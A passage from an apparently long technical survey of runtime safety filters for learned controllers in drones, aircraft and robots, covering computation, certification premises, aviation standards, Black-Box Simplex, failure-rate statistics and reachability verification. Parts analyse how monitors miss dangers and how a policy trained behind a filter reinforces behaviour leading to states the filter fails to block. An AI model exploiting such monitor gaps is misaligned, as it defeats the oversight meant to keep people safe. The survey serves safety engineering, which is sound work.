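An explicit formula or a table of solutions, calculated in advance, lets the machine run the filter without a solver. According to *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025), the known formulas generally require the problem to have a particular structure. Tables suit machines with few state variables. For the chain of five pendulums in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, a classical method had not found the largest safe set after 24 hours. An approximate method took about a second but produced a smaller set, so the filter forbids some safe actions.

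The filter of Ogri and colleagues starts a new optimisation only when the remaining safety margin, or the gap between the applied action and the action the controller requests, reaches a threshold. Until the new result is ready, it keeps applying the last action, so the thresholds allow for the computing delay. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter maintained safety with fewer optimisations than one that ran at fixed intervals. However, the machine follows its controller less closely between updates, and the proof covers only linear systems.

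When Dao and colleagues limited their solver to 100 iterations, no calculation took longer than 8 milliseconds and every replayed flight succeeded. Between 2% and 6% of steps reached the limit. When such a step ended without an acceptable solution, the machine used the fallback's action instead of the optimiser's. The fallback acted in 2.4% to 5.5% of steps, depending on the version of the controller, compared with 2.0% to 11.5% without the limit. The test covered only one manoeuvre, so it does not show that stopping early is harmless in general.

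**Approximating the filter with a neural network.** For the car's steering, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* replaced the exact safety calculation with a network that scored 128 possible commands. This took 5.47 milliseconds, only slightly less than the exact filter's 5.95, but the amount of computation is the same at every step. The guarantee is weaker, because the car is certain only to end up within some distance of the safe set, and that distance depends on the network's error.

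Tscholl and colleagues also simulated a filter that needs less computation because it treats the quadrotor as a point whose acceleration can change instantly. Below 1 metre per second, the resulting error was small, and they suggest that the simpler model may even be preferable at those speeds. At higher speeds, the error grew rapidly, and the drone passed obstacles with almost no clearance.

**Moving the computation off the machine.** The filter ran on the ground laptop, and its commands reached the quadrotor by Wi-Fi about 80 milliseconds after the measurement they were based on. The filter compensated by predicting the quadrotor's future state, but the delay and errors in the motor model still took the quadrotor outside the set of states with a proven backup manoeuvre in 2.8% of steps. All four flights avoided collisions because the filter had enlarged every obstacle by a safety margin.

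## How does a permanent filter help to certify a learned controller?

Developers accept the drawbacks of running a filter partly because it can simplify certification, in which an authority decides whether a system meets the standards for its class. In commercial aviation, for example, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, and developers must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than that.

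For ordinary flight software, engineers follow the DO-178C standard, tracing the code to written requirements and testing that it does what the requirements demand and nothing else. Little in a neural network can be traced this way. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in the source code of a learned component corresponds to a design intention, and that neither code-coverage tests nor formal proofs can yet rule out unintended behaviour. With a permanent filter, engineers can verify the filter instead and treat the network as a black box.

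### The argument and its premises

The safety argument has four premises:

1. The fallback controller keeps the machine safe from every state in which it may have to take over.
2. The monitor hands over control while the machine is still in such a state.
3. The switch then sends the fallback controller's commands, and no others, to the machine.
4. The model and the sensor readings are accurate enough for the proofs to hold on the real machine.

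If all four are true and the machine starts in a safe state, it stays safe whatever actions the policy outputs, so the policy needs no safety proof of its own.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, checked this reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition under which the monitor leaves the policy in control, and G a condition that describes where the fallback controller can safely take over. An engineer has to prove three statements:

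- At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
- While the policy is in control, S stays true, and G is true whenever M is not.
- From any state where G is true, the fallback controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

None of them involves the network's weights or training. But a real monitor checks M only at intervals, so the proof needs a limit on how far the policy can move the machine between checks. Slagel and colleagues take that limit from assumptions about the machine, such as its top speed.

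In one of their examples, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance D behind it. Suppose both fly at between 5 and 15 metres per second, the follower can slow down by 5 metres per second each second, D is 20 metres, and the monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the follower flies at 15 metres per second and the leader at 5. The gap shrinks by 5 metres before the next check and by another 10 metres while the follower slows to the leader's speed. The monitor can therefore leave the policy in control only if the gap exceeds 35 metres.

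The verification also showed that the proof needed a limit on the time between checks, which must not exceed the time the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest (2 seconds here). However, the switching condition printed in the paper gives only 29.4 metres for these numbers. Either the formula contains a misprint or the proof uses an assumption that the paper does not state. Engineers who rely on a machine-checked proof therefore have to confirm that the condition in their software is the one the prover checked, and that it describes their machine.

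### The evidence each premise needs

Engineers need tests of the fallback controller with worn parts and heavy loads, and a proof or analysis that covers every state in which it might take over. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard known as F3269, calls these states the fallback's coverage. The monitor has its own coverage, the states in which engineers have shown that it detects misbehaviour. The whole system is covered only where the two overlap. If a drone's emergency landing works only over open ground and its obstacle monitor works only by day, the system is covered only over open ground by day, and the designer must make sure that nobody uses it in other conditions.

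The premise does not hold if the drone leaves that region, or if the fallback controller is not ready when the monitor selects it. ASTM requires the fallback controller's output to be available at that moment, and requires the designer to detect and handle failures in the filter's components.

A monitor can identify every danger correctly and still act too late. ASTM separates the outer bounds that the machine must never cross from a trigger threshold inside them. The gap between them has to allow for the entire recovery: detecting the problem, choosing and starting a fallback controller, switching to it, and completing the manoeuvre. Designers have to measure these delays, starting from the sensor reading.

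A wide gap causes more false alarms, and measures against false alarms can delay a necessary switch. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a monitor that chooses between neural networks for a drone taxiing along a runway. Under one rule, the monitor changes networks only after the camera image has been unclear for 10 seconds, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. At 5 metres per second, the drone would roll 50 metres in that time. Such a delay may be acceptable for choosing the better of two adequate networks, but not for keeping the drone on the runway.

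Tests and analysis must show that exactly one controller commands the machine at any time and that switching between controllers does not cause a dangerous jolt. The switch can fail if the network shares a computer with the filter and crashes it or uses up the filter's processing time. Running the network on separate hardware reduces this risk.

**The model and the sensors.** This premise holds only if the model matches the real machine and the sensor data are checked during operation. ASTM assigns these checks to an *input manager*, a verified component that examines the data before the monitor and the fallback controller use them. It can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees because no such heading exists. If the compass reads 90 degrees when the aircraft points to 120, the input manager can detect the error only by comparing the reading with other sensors or with the aircraft's recent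 motion.

### Faults that mislead the policy and the monitor together

A single sensor fault can both cause an unsafe proposal and hide it from the monitor. Suppose a policy and its monitor both use one camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline. Dirt on the lens could make the policy steer left while the monitor calculates that the aircraft is going straight. The safety argument covers any bad steering, but only if the monitor's information is correct. In Zongo and Wei's simulations of delivery drones, corrupted satellite positioning data reached both the policy and the filter.

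He and Schumann simulated a dirty camera lens in a flight simulator by blocking part of the image and moving the blocked patch around. One network performed very well overall but failed when the patch was in certain places. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor switches to the less sensitive network when it detects dirt in one of those places, and to a verified fallback controller when neither network is good enough.

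This design uses the monitor to improve performance as well as safety, but it makes the certification argument harder. The monitor has to detect the dirt reliably, and it relies on a map, built from simulated runs, of the conditions in which each network works. The second network is itself unverified, so whether it can be trusted depends on how accurate that map is.

Separate sensors give better protection if they do not fail for the same reason. A camera and a laser scanner, for example, may both perform badly in fog. Engineers therefore need evidence about common causes of failure as well as each sensor's failure rate.

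### Black-Box Simplex: checking each plan

Sometimes engineers cannot verify a fallback controller in advance, for example because it is a neural network or solves a difficult optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verification in advance with a check during operation. The fallback controller extends the policy's command into a plan, and if a checker rejects the plan, the machine follows the last one that the checker accepted. The simulation of 15 F-16s used this design.

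The checker tests whether the plan is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays within its limits while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, under any disturbances the model allows. A check that takes too long counts as a rejection.

The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a stored plan that is permanently safe. At each step, it either adopts another permanently safe plan or keeps the old one. After it executes the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state. The proof requires a correct checker, an accurate model and a safe initial plan, but makes no assumptions about the policy or the fallback controller.

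The safety proof would also hold for a checker that rejected every new plan, though the machine would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the policy keeps control. Each of the policy's commands must leave the machine in a state from which a safe plan exists, the fallback controller must find such a plan whenever there is one, and the checker must accept every safe plan. A poor fallback controller can therefore reduce performance but does not make the machine unsafe.

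No computer can simulate forever, so the checker needs a way to recognise a final state from which the system will remain safe. For a car, that could be a stop at the side of the road. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the checker for the F-16s looks for a state in which every aircraft has been flying nearly level, and the distance between every pair has been growing, for several seconds. The aircraft fly straight from there. The squared distance between two objects moving at constant velocity is an upward-opening quadratic function of time, so once it starts growing it never shrinks again.

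In simulation, the check prevented collisions and also interfered less than the collision-avoidance networks acting alone:

| Simulated aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent all four on a wide detour, while the checker allowed much more direct paths. In a separate test, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The checker rejected 10 plans, and every robot reached its target without a collision.

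A margin of half a foot between fighter jets is acceptable only because the checker predicted the flights with the same model that simulated them. On real aircraft, the checker would have to allow for wind, sensor error and errors in the model. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots by calculating all the states they could reach, which took about 2 milliseconds. But the robots' equations are linear, which makes the calculation much easier than it would be for aircraft.

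Computing time is also a constraint for the aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Without faster code or parallel processors, a real system would often have to continue with the stored plan.

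Certification with Black-Box Simplex does not require a proof that the fallback controller is safe, but it relies more on the checker. The checker's simulation or reachability software becomes safety-critical, and an error in its model can make it accept a dangerous plan from either unverified controller.

### Why dependence weakens the argument

If the premises were certain, it would not matter how often the policy proposed an unsafe action. In practice, each has some chance of being false when the filter is needed. A sensor reading may arrive late, for example, or a brake may be weaker than the model assumes. If each unsafe proposal has the same chance of getting through, then

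failures per hour = unsafe proposals per hour × probability that the filter misses one.

With a miss probability of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Unsafe proposals | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| 10 per hour | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| 1 per hour | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 per million hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per billion hours |

The filter is the same in every row. To reach one failure per billion hours with a policy that makes 10 unsafe proposals an hour, engineers would need a filter that misses only 1 in 10 billion of those proposals.

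A dependent policy routinely proposes unsafe actions. In the two-dimensional docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, policies trained without a penalty triggered the switch 137 times per flight. If each intervention had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, there would be a failure in about 1 flight in 70. For the three-dimensional policies that triggered the switch once in 1,000 flights, there would be a failure in about 1 flight in 10 million. These figures are rough, because many interventions are consecutive steps of one event and a single missed step may do no harm. They still show how much the system's safety can depend on the policy, which is supposed to be irrelevant to the argument.

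Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection, separates systems that rarely have to act from those that act often or continuously. Its main standard, IEC 61508, puts a system in *low-demand mode* if it has to act no more than once a year, as a fire sprinkler might. Engineers then assess the average probability that it fails when needed. A system that has to act more often, or that works continuously like the steering of a car, has to meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

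The same filter can meet a high safety level when its failures are counted per demand but miss even the lowest when they are counted per hour. In low-demand mode, a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 can qualify for level 3 of the standard's four safety levels. With 10 demands an hour, that system would fail about once in 1,000 hours. For frequent use, even level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

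Multiplying the two averages can overstate the risk if the filter fails by breaking down rather than by missing individual proposals. Suppose a monitor breaks down once in 100,000 hours and technicians test it every 1,000 hours. A breakdown then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action 0.5% of the time. With 10 unsafe proposals an hour, multiplying gives one accident every 20 hours. But the first unsafe proposal after a breakdown causes the accident, so accidents cannot happen more often than the breakdowns themselves, which occur once in 100,000 hours.

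Multiplication can also greatly understate the risk, because a filter's misses are seldom spread evenly. For example, a monitor might miss half of all unsafe proposals when the sun is low and none otherwise. If 1 in 5,000 unsafe proposals in its tests occurs in low sun, its average miss probability is 1 in 10,000. But if low sun also makes the policy less reliable, 1 in 10 of the policy's unsafe proposals might occur then, and the monitor would miss 1 in 20 overall. At one unsafe proposal per 100 hours, the system would fail once in 2,000 hours, whereas multiplying by the miss probability from the tests gives once in a million hours.

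Training can produce the same pattern without any shared weakness. If an unsafe action earns more reward and the filter fails to block it in certain states, the learning algorithm reinforces behavior that leads to those states. This happened to the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained behind a loosely set filter. In Wu and colleagues' robot games, the same learned filter also protected some policies much better than others.

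A miss probability measured on random unsafe actions, or on another policy's actions, is therefore poor evidence. Engineers need to test the filter on actions proposed by the policy they intend to deploy, and record how often and under what conditions those actions are unsafe.

### What the aviation bodies accept

Aviation bodies differ on how much a monitor can replace evidence about the network. ASTM's practice is the most favourable to monitors. Its current edition, F3269-21, was published in November 2021 and is listed as active. It allows run-time assurance to replace or supplement verification of an untrusted component during design. The committee wrote it for drones, although parts may also apply to crewed aircraft.

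ASTM's strictest requirements apply to the filter. Designers must develop the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback controller to the level of assurance that a safety assessment dictates. ASTM asks much less of the learned component. It recommends that designers test the component well enough to ensure it performs as intended, and that they not use run-time assurance to make up for poor design. It also recommends preventing frequent switching and defining an acceptable rate of false alarms. No mandatory requirement limits how often the learned component may trigger the monitor, so a policy that depends on the filter could comply if the safety assessment allowed it.

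An ASTM standard is not a regulatory approval. When the committee wrote F3269-21, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with learned components. According to Cofer, the goal of the 2017 edition was a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would accept as sufficient, so that developers could improve the learned component without having the whole aircraft recertified. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but is not a means of compliance. It favours gradual introduction and distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that continue to learn in operation. A policy frozen after training belongs to the first group, whether or not it has a filter.

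The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for much more evidence about the learned part. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists controls on how developers collect, select and label training data, along with tests of the model's robustness and performance on new data. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. It also expects monitoring in operation, a workable human role and explanations suited to the system's users.

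A monitor can contribute to this evidence but replace only part of it. He and Schumann sort the objectives in EASA's 2021 guidance into five groups: the concept of operations, safety assessment, data management, learning management and safety risk mitigation. A runtime monitor mainly serves safety risk mitigation, and full certification requires meeting the objectives in every group. EASA does want the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It also accepts that a software tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its outputs. The argument for a permanent filter is similar, but EASA's statement concerns tools, not flight controllers.

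Most of EASA's framework is still in development. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025). In June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

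Industry is writing a separate standard for developing machine-learning components, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only models that are trained on examples labeled with the correct answer (supervised learning) and that stop learning before deployment. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue, so most of the policies discussed so far would be outside the first issue's scope, even with a perfect filter.

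The draft also applies only up to development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A filter may help here because ARP4754A, the general guideline for aircraft systems, lets designers develop one component to a lower level if an accident would also require an independent component to fail. For a catastrophic hazard, they could develop the filter to level A and the learned component to level C.

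That reduction is justified only if unsafe output from the learned component counts as a failure. A policy that depends on the filter produces unsafe output in normal operation, so the filter is the only real protection. Sharing a sensor would also make the two components less independent.

SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of 30 June 2027.

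### Three aircraft with runtime protection

**A taxiing aircraft with several monitors.** Cofer presented a demonstrator from Collins Aerospace in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images, and a controller steers by that estimate. Three monitors make their own estimates:

- One uses satellite navigation.
- One finds the painted line with conventional image processing.
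- One calculates movement from acceleration measurements, for use when the other two are unavailable.

A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence. The logic of the selector and of the component that chooses the response is derived from formal specifications with a proof of correctness. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when the system should resume normal taxiing.

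The system can slow the aircraft as well as stop it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids unnecessary stops, which matter because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard to others.

The developers used badly trained networks to provoke errors. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These are individual runs, and Cofer gives no success rate or rate of unnecessary stops.

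The three monitors also use different sensors but are not fully independent. The image-processing monitor corrects the satellite-based position, and the acceleration-based monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better, so an error in one could spread to the others. Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because conventional software can detect the line and stopping is usually safe.

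The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has been in service on the F-16 since late 2014. ASTM uses this type of system as its worked example and treats the pilot as the unverified component. A pilot's licence is some evidence of competence, but it does not rule out disorientation or loss of consciousness. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited the system with saving about ten pilots.

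This is the strongest operational record of the three, but the filter rarely intervenes because pilots normally avoid the ground themselves. In the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, the student's instructor was also telling him by radio to recover. The record therefore supports adding a filter to an already competent controller, but it provides little evidence about a controller that approaches the ground in normal operation and relies on the filter to pull it up. A count of rescues also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that it started unnecessarily.

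The X-62A is an F-16 modified to test unfamiliar flight controls. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, learned agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

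ASTM's practice allows a human to serve as the fallback, and the safety pilots had a similar role. Their presence made it acceptable to fly software that changed quickly and had not been proven safe. But the flights were supervised research and did not certify the agents for routine use. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

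## What evidence would justify removing a filter?

A policy with a permanent filter needs no safety proof of its own. If the filter is removed, the developer has to show that the policy alone keeps the machine out of the forbidden states, starting from every state it may reach in operation. These include states that the filter kept the machine out of. For example, the car with policy A never passed the 5-metre mark at full speed while its filter was on, but it does so on every trip without the filter.

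To justify removing a filter, developers need evidence that the machine cannot reach a forbidden state from any possible starting state when the learned policy controls it alone, under any wind, wear or sensor error they expect. Tests check only a sample of the states the machine can reach. Formal verification covers all of them, but only for a mathematical model of the machine.

### How much clean tests can prove

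Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes. The probability of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications. For smaller n, the exact formula is better. It gives the 13% bound for the X-62A's 21 flights, while 3/n gives 14%.

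| Clean, independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 episodes | 3% |
| 1,000 episodes | 0.3% |
| 1 million hours | 3 per million hours |
| 3 billion hours | 1 per billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years of operation, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count restarts from zero.

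A million simulated machines running at real-time speed could supply the required hours in 125 days, but the result would cover only the kinds of accident the simulator can reproduce.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble operation. Hamilton and colleagues tested each training method 1,000 times, but they spread those tests over ten policies. The policy to be deployed would therefore have only 100 tests, and even with no failures, the rule would limit its failure rate only to 3%. A thousand flights on one calm day have a similar weakness, because they test the controller in only one set of weather conditions.

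A policy's failure rate can depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that their drone policy kept its minimum separation in 100% of runs under baseline conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. A thousand baseline runs without a failure would have supported an upper bound of 0.3% on the baseline failure rate, but the same policy failed in 45% of runs in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, it still failed in 5% of those runs.

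### Why accident-free trials with the filter on do not count

A record of safe operation with the filter on is evidence about the policy and the filter together. Policy A would pass a million trials with the filter on and crash in the first trial without it. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained with a filter but no safety reward was a less extreme example of the same problem.

Filtered trials can still provide evidence if the developer counts interventions instead of accidents. Until the first intervention, the machine receives the same actions as it would without the filter, so under the same disturbances it passes through the same states. If the filter always intervenes before an accident, then

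probability of an accident without the filter ≤ probability of at least one intervention with it.

The developer can therefore count every episode with an intervention as a failure and apply the 3/n rule. A thousand filtered episodes without an intervention put an upper bound of 0.3% on the unfiltered accident rate, as long as operating conditions stay the same. The PPO pendulum policies of Hamilton and colleagues, which never triggered their switch, would pass this test, but their unpenalised docking policies would not.

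After the filter first intervenes, the rest of the episode provides no evidence that would justify removing it. The filter has moved the machine to a state that the policy might never have reached alone, and we don't know what the policy would have done in the more dangerous state.

### How verification covers every state

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states where a test follows one run. In its simplest form, it works like this:

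1. Draw a box around all the permitted starting states.
2. Calculate bounds on the actions that the policy may propose anywhere in the box.
3. From these bounds and a model of the machine, calculate a new box that contains every state the machine could be in one step later.
4. Repeat until the end of the chosen period, and compare each box with the forbidden states.

If no box contains a forbidden state, the policy is safe in the model for that period from every starting state in the first box. A box that contains a forbidden state doesn't prove the policy unsafe, because the box may include states the policy never reaches.

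The second step uses *bound propagation*. Each neuron in the network calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a function to it, often max(0, z). This function has a kink at zero. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the method replaces the kinked function with two straight lines, an upper bound of (z + 1)/2 and a lower bound of 0. At z = 0 the upper line gives 0.5, although the true value is 0. The method carries such lines through all the layers and obtains linear bounds on the action:

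W₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂ for every state x in the box.

The gaps add up across many neurons. *Branch and bound* reduces them by splitting the box of states into smaller boxes, or by treating z below zero and z above zero as separate cases, since the function is an exact straight line in each. But 50 neurons with two cases each can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

Errors also grow from one time step to the next. Suppose the policy corrects a deviation x by subtracting x/2 at every step. If x starts between 1 and 2, it is between 0.5 and 1 after one step. A crude method does not account for the correction's dependence on x, so it subtracts any number between 0.5 and 1 from any number between 1 and 2 and gets a range from 0 to 1.5. The width of the true range halves at each step while the width of the calculated one grows by half, so after ten steps they are about 0.001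 and 58.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this error in *Closing the Loop* by expressing later states in terms of the starting state, which preserves such connections. Their program, CLIPPER, can also divide the set of states partway through a run. In two tests with the same number of subdivisions, doing so gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than dividing only the starting states.

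Reachability analysis of this kind covers a limited time. A proof without a time limit can use a barrier function h. The developer has to show that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) when u = π(x), at every state x with h(x) ≥ 0.

This is the condition that a barrier filter enforces while the machine runs. A policy that satisfies it throughout the safe set would never trigger the filter, so the filter would be redundant in the model. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, explains how to check such conditions and how to train a controller and its certificate together, using the counterexamples from failed checks.

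### What the tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their programs each year in a friendly competition on neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest one, with four programs and 12 benchmarks. These are some results for CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich:

| Task | State variables | Network | Period | Result |
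|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proof in 3.2 s |
| Simple car model reaches a goal | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 10 s | Proof in 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor reaches an altitude | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s | Proof in 33.4 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Proof in 411.6 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Proof in 2.3 s |
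| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s | No proof after 95 s |

The proofs cover narrow sets of starting states. The quadrotor starts within 0.4 metres of a given point in each direction, at no more than 0.4 metres per second along each axis, exactly level and not rotating, so the proof does not cover a quadrotor that a gust has already tilted. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume.

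The spacecraft benchmark is close to the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues and has a similar speed limit. CORA's simulated flights appeared stable, but the set of states it calculated grew too large to be useful. The benchmark also covers only part of a flight. It lasts 40 seconds, or 40 steps, while even the fast flights of the unpenalised policies averaged 176 steps with the filter off.

Verification can also find faults. Of eight variants of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, CORA proved three safe and found violations in the other five. Developers can make a proof easier with robust training, which exposes the network to disturbed versions of each state. For the robot in the table, this reduced the computing time for the proof by a factor of about 180.

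Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other programs on discrete-time versions of many of the same problems. CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 instances and CORA for eight. CLIPPER proved the requirements in six of the eight instances where they hold, but no program proved them for the quadrotor or the spacecraft. The quadrotor failure does not contradict CORA's proof for the quadrotor, because the controlled quadrotor behaves differently in the discrete-time version.

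Larger machines are harder to verify because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten divisions per variable give 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that industry widely relies on sampled tests because they scale better, although they cannot provide a formal guarantee.

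Network size also limits these methods. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes them as practical for networks with hundreds of neurons, and describes direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons as intractable. It proposes adding a small tracking controller, which keeps the machine close to the planned path, and verifying that controller instead. The proof then depends on a small component, much as it does with a filter.

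For a policy that uses a camera, the model must also include the images. Akinwande and colleagues study an emergency-braking problem with only two state variables, distance and speed, in which a second network generates the images. Earlier researchers could analyse at most three control steps at once, or 0.15 seconds, and left 38.7% of the states undecided, with neither a proof of safety nor a crash in simulation. An undecided state can be proved safe without analysing the braking network if drag alone would stop the car in time. Even a complete proof would apply only to the generated images, so the developer would still have to show that a real camera produces similar ones.

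### Verifying a filter is easier

A proof about a filter does not have to cover the learned controller. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built a Simplex switch for a one-tenth-scale racing car. At each control step, the switch calculates all the states the car could reach within a short time if it held its current steering and throttle. If this set touches a wall or an obstacle, a safety controller takes over until the learned controller has proposed safe actions for 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds.

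The calculation needs four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Musau and colleagues used it with a network that steers from camera images, two networks that read nine laser distances each, and a linear policy that reads 271. They did not have to analyse any of them. A developer who wanted to run the same four controllers without a filter would need a separate proof for each, and the proof for the camera-based network would need a model of the camera.

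The filter has its own gaps. It needs a known map, and a short prediction does not prove that the safety controller can recover from the state in which it takes over. Engineers must establish that separately, along with the other premises of a permanent filter. Removing the filter relieves them of some of this work but not all of it:

| | Keep the filter | Remove the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Components to verify | Fallback controller, monitor and switch | The policy network |
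| Accurate model and sensors | Necessary | Necessary |
| New policy after retraining | The filter's proof still holds | A new proof of the policy |
| Heavier payload or weaker brakes | New check of the filter | New check of the policy |

Completing the right-hand column may be manageable for a small network on a simple machine, but no current method can do it for the large networks that developers most want to use.

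### Silent observers and simulated tests

A developer without a proof can still gather evidence in stages. One method is to run the filter as a *silent observer*, which checks every proposed action and records what it would have changed, but lets the policy's action through. If the policy brakes by itself a moment later, the intervention would have been unnecessary. The developer couldn't learn this with the filter active, because it would have intervened before the policy braked.

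The filter does not protect the machine during such a run, so a real machine needs another safeguard, such as a safety pilot or a second filter that intervenes only when the danger is closer. The record also omits any danger the filter fails to recognise, such as an obstacle its sensors miss.

Would-be interventions are more frequent than accidents, so a developer can detect a problem sooner by counting them. Suppose a policy has one would-be intervention per 100 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of them would end in an accident. The accident rate is then one per 100,000 hours, but the developer can estimate the rate of would-be interventions after perhaps a thousand hours. The fraction that would end in an accident is much harder to measure, and it may rise in weather that the tests did not include.

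In simulation, the developer can turn the filter off and let the machine crash. Episodes can begin in the states that the filter used to prevent, like the near-collisions that Gadipudi and colleagues constructed for training. The developer can also add faults such as sensor noise, noisy actions, delayed inputs and missing observations, which Senczyszyn and colleagues list alongside changes in the surroundings. A policy that crashes in these tests still needs its filter, but one that passes may fail where the simulator is inaccurate.

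Reachability analysis cannot support removing a language model's classifiers, because a language model has no equations of motion and no computed safe set. The evidence has to come from tests, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute ran in September 2026 on a language model with its classifiers switched off.

### Therac-25: software that had relied on interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

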